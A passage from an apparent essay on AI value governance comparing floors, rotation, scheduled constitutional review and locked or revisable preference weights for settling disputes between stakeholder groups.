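On these figures, taking turns looks best for anyone who worries about losing, and a locked draw looks worst. The figures are based on the assumptions that both groups are equally easy to serve, that every year matters equally and that neither group does anything irreversible.

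#### Floors

A floor guarantees each group a minimum, and it takes more from the winners when the losing group is hard to serve. If a year of service were worth 4 to the losers instead of 10, a floor of 20 would take five years instead of two, and the winners would get 50 instead of 80. The strictest version makes the smallest return as large as possible. In an example from Fan and colleagues, returns of 10 and 0 rank above returns of 4 and 4 under equal weights. Under the strict rule, 4 and 4 ranks higher, although its total is 2 lower.

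The floor has to apply to what a group actually receives. A floor of 20 on expected returns would change nothing, because a single coin toss already gives each group an expected 50. If a group can leave, the floor should at least match the group's best alternative, for the same reason that Ruth and Karl's safest draw covers only what a fight would destroy.

#### Rotation

Taking turns suits small decisions that come up often. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household with different tastes and should consider who got their favorite in previous weeks. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes between fairness over the long term, at regular intervals and at every moment. If two groups take yearly turns, the result is fair at the end of every second year, but one group is ahead in between.

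Going first is an advantage if people care more about the near future. If each year counts 90% as much as the year before and the turns continue indefinitely, the first group gets about 53% of the total value. If each year counts only half as much, that group gets two-thirds. The groups can toss a coin for the first turn, which puts much less at stake than a draw for permanent control.

A more serious problem is that one group can use its turn to do something the next can't undo. If Ruth goes first and builds her dam, Karl's turn will come too late to save the forest. Rotation would therefore need limits on irreversible actions, which would stop Ruth from building the dam even during her own turn. Businesses that rely on an AI system would also have to adapt each time its values changed.

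#### Scheduled renegotiation

Beltoft and colleagues propose reviewing an AI constitution at regular intervals. The reviewing body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. The constitution would include the minority's version of each contested provision beside the main text, and a later review could adopt that version. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it concerned values, persisted after informed discussion and belonged to an identifiable group.

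Scheduled reviews give the losers a reason to stay, because they have another chance to win. Each review happens on a fixed date, whoever lost the last one, unlike the second toss that Benjamin wanted. But both sides will probably spend time and money trying to influence each review, and the winners may use their position to win the next one.

In a simulation of the process by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the reviewing body. That condition is demanding, and real stakeholders would first have to agree on how to choose the body. The researchers acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes value judgments that nobody has democratically authorised.

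Later stakeholders can change the weights without making the outcome much worse for the first ones. Pitis calculates the effect for a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play. Judged by the first day's preferences, the best plan is worth 3.200. If each day's weights are 95% inherited and 5% new, the resulting plan is worth 3.163, about 1% less. If the agent ignores earlier preferences, the value falls to 2.635. Resetting the weights at fixed intervals is simpler, but in the original example the agent would play at every reset.

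#### Locked and revisable weights

Locking the weights protects the winners of a draw from the operator and from losers who want another draw. It also preserves every mistake in the original procedure. OpenAI's survey included only people who could read English, used prompts the company selected, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. Few people would want its results to bind an AI system permanently, and OpenAI calls the work an early experiment.

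The strongest reason to keep weights revisable is that the people who set them don't represent everyone who will live with them. Stakeholders change their minds, and new ones arrive. Pitis warns that strict consistency amounts to a dictatorship of the first period, because whatever people want at the start decides everything afterwards. OpenAI also argues that developers need a way to revise rules as they learn from experience, and that publishing the rules forces them to make any change explicit.

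Publication does not stop the operator from making a change that the losers of a draw would reject or that takes away what they were promised. Revisable weights are therefore much safer for stakeholders who have a say in the revision. As a compromise, Beltoft and colleagues suggest keeping commitments based on human rights and democratic values relatively fixed while leaving more practical provisions open to revision.

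A system that drew lots over values could extend this compromise by locking the floor and the review dates while letting the weights change at each review. This combination is untested. The losers would know the least they will get and when they can next ask for more, but only if the operator can't change the floor or the dates on its own.
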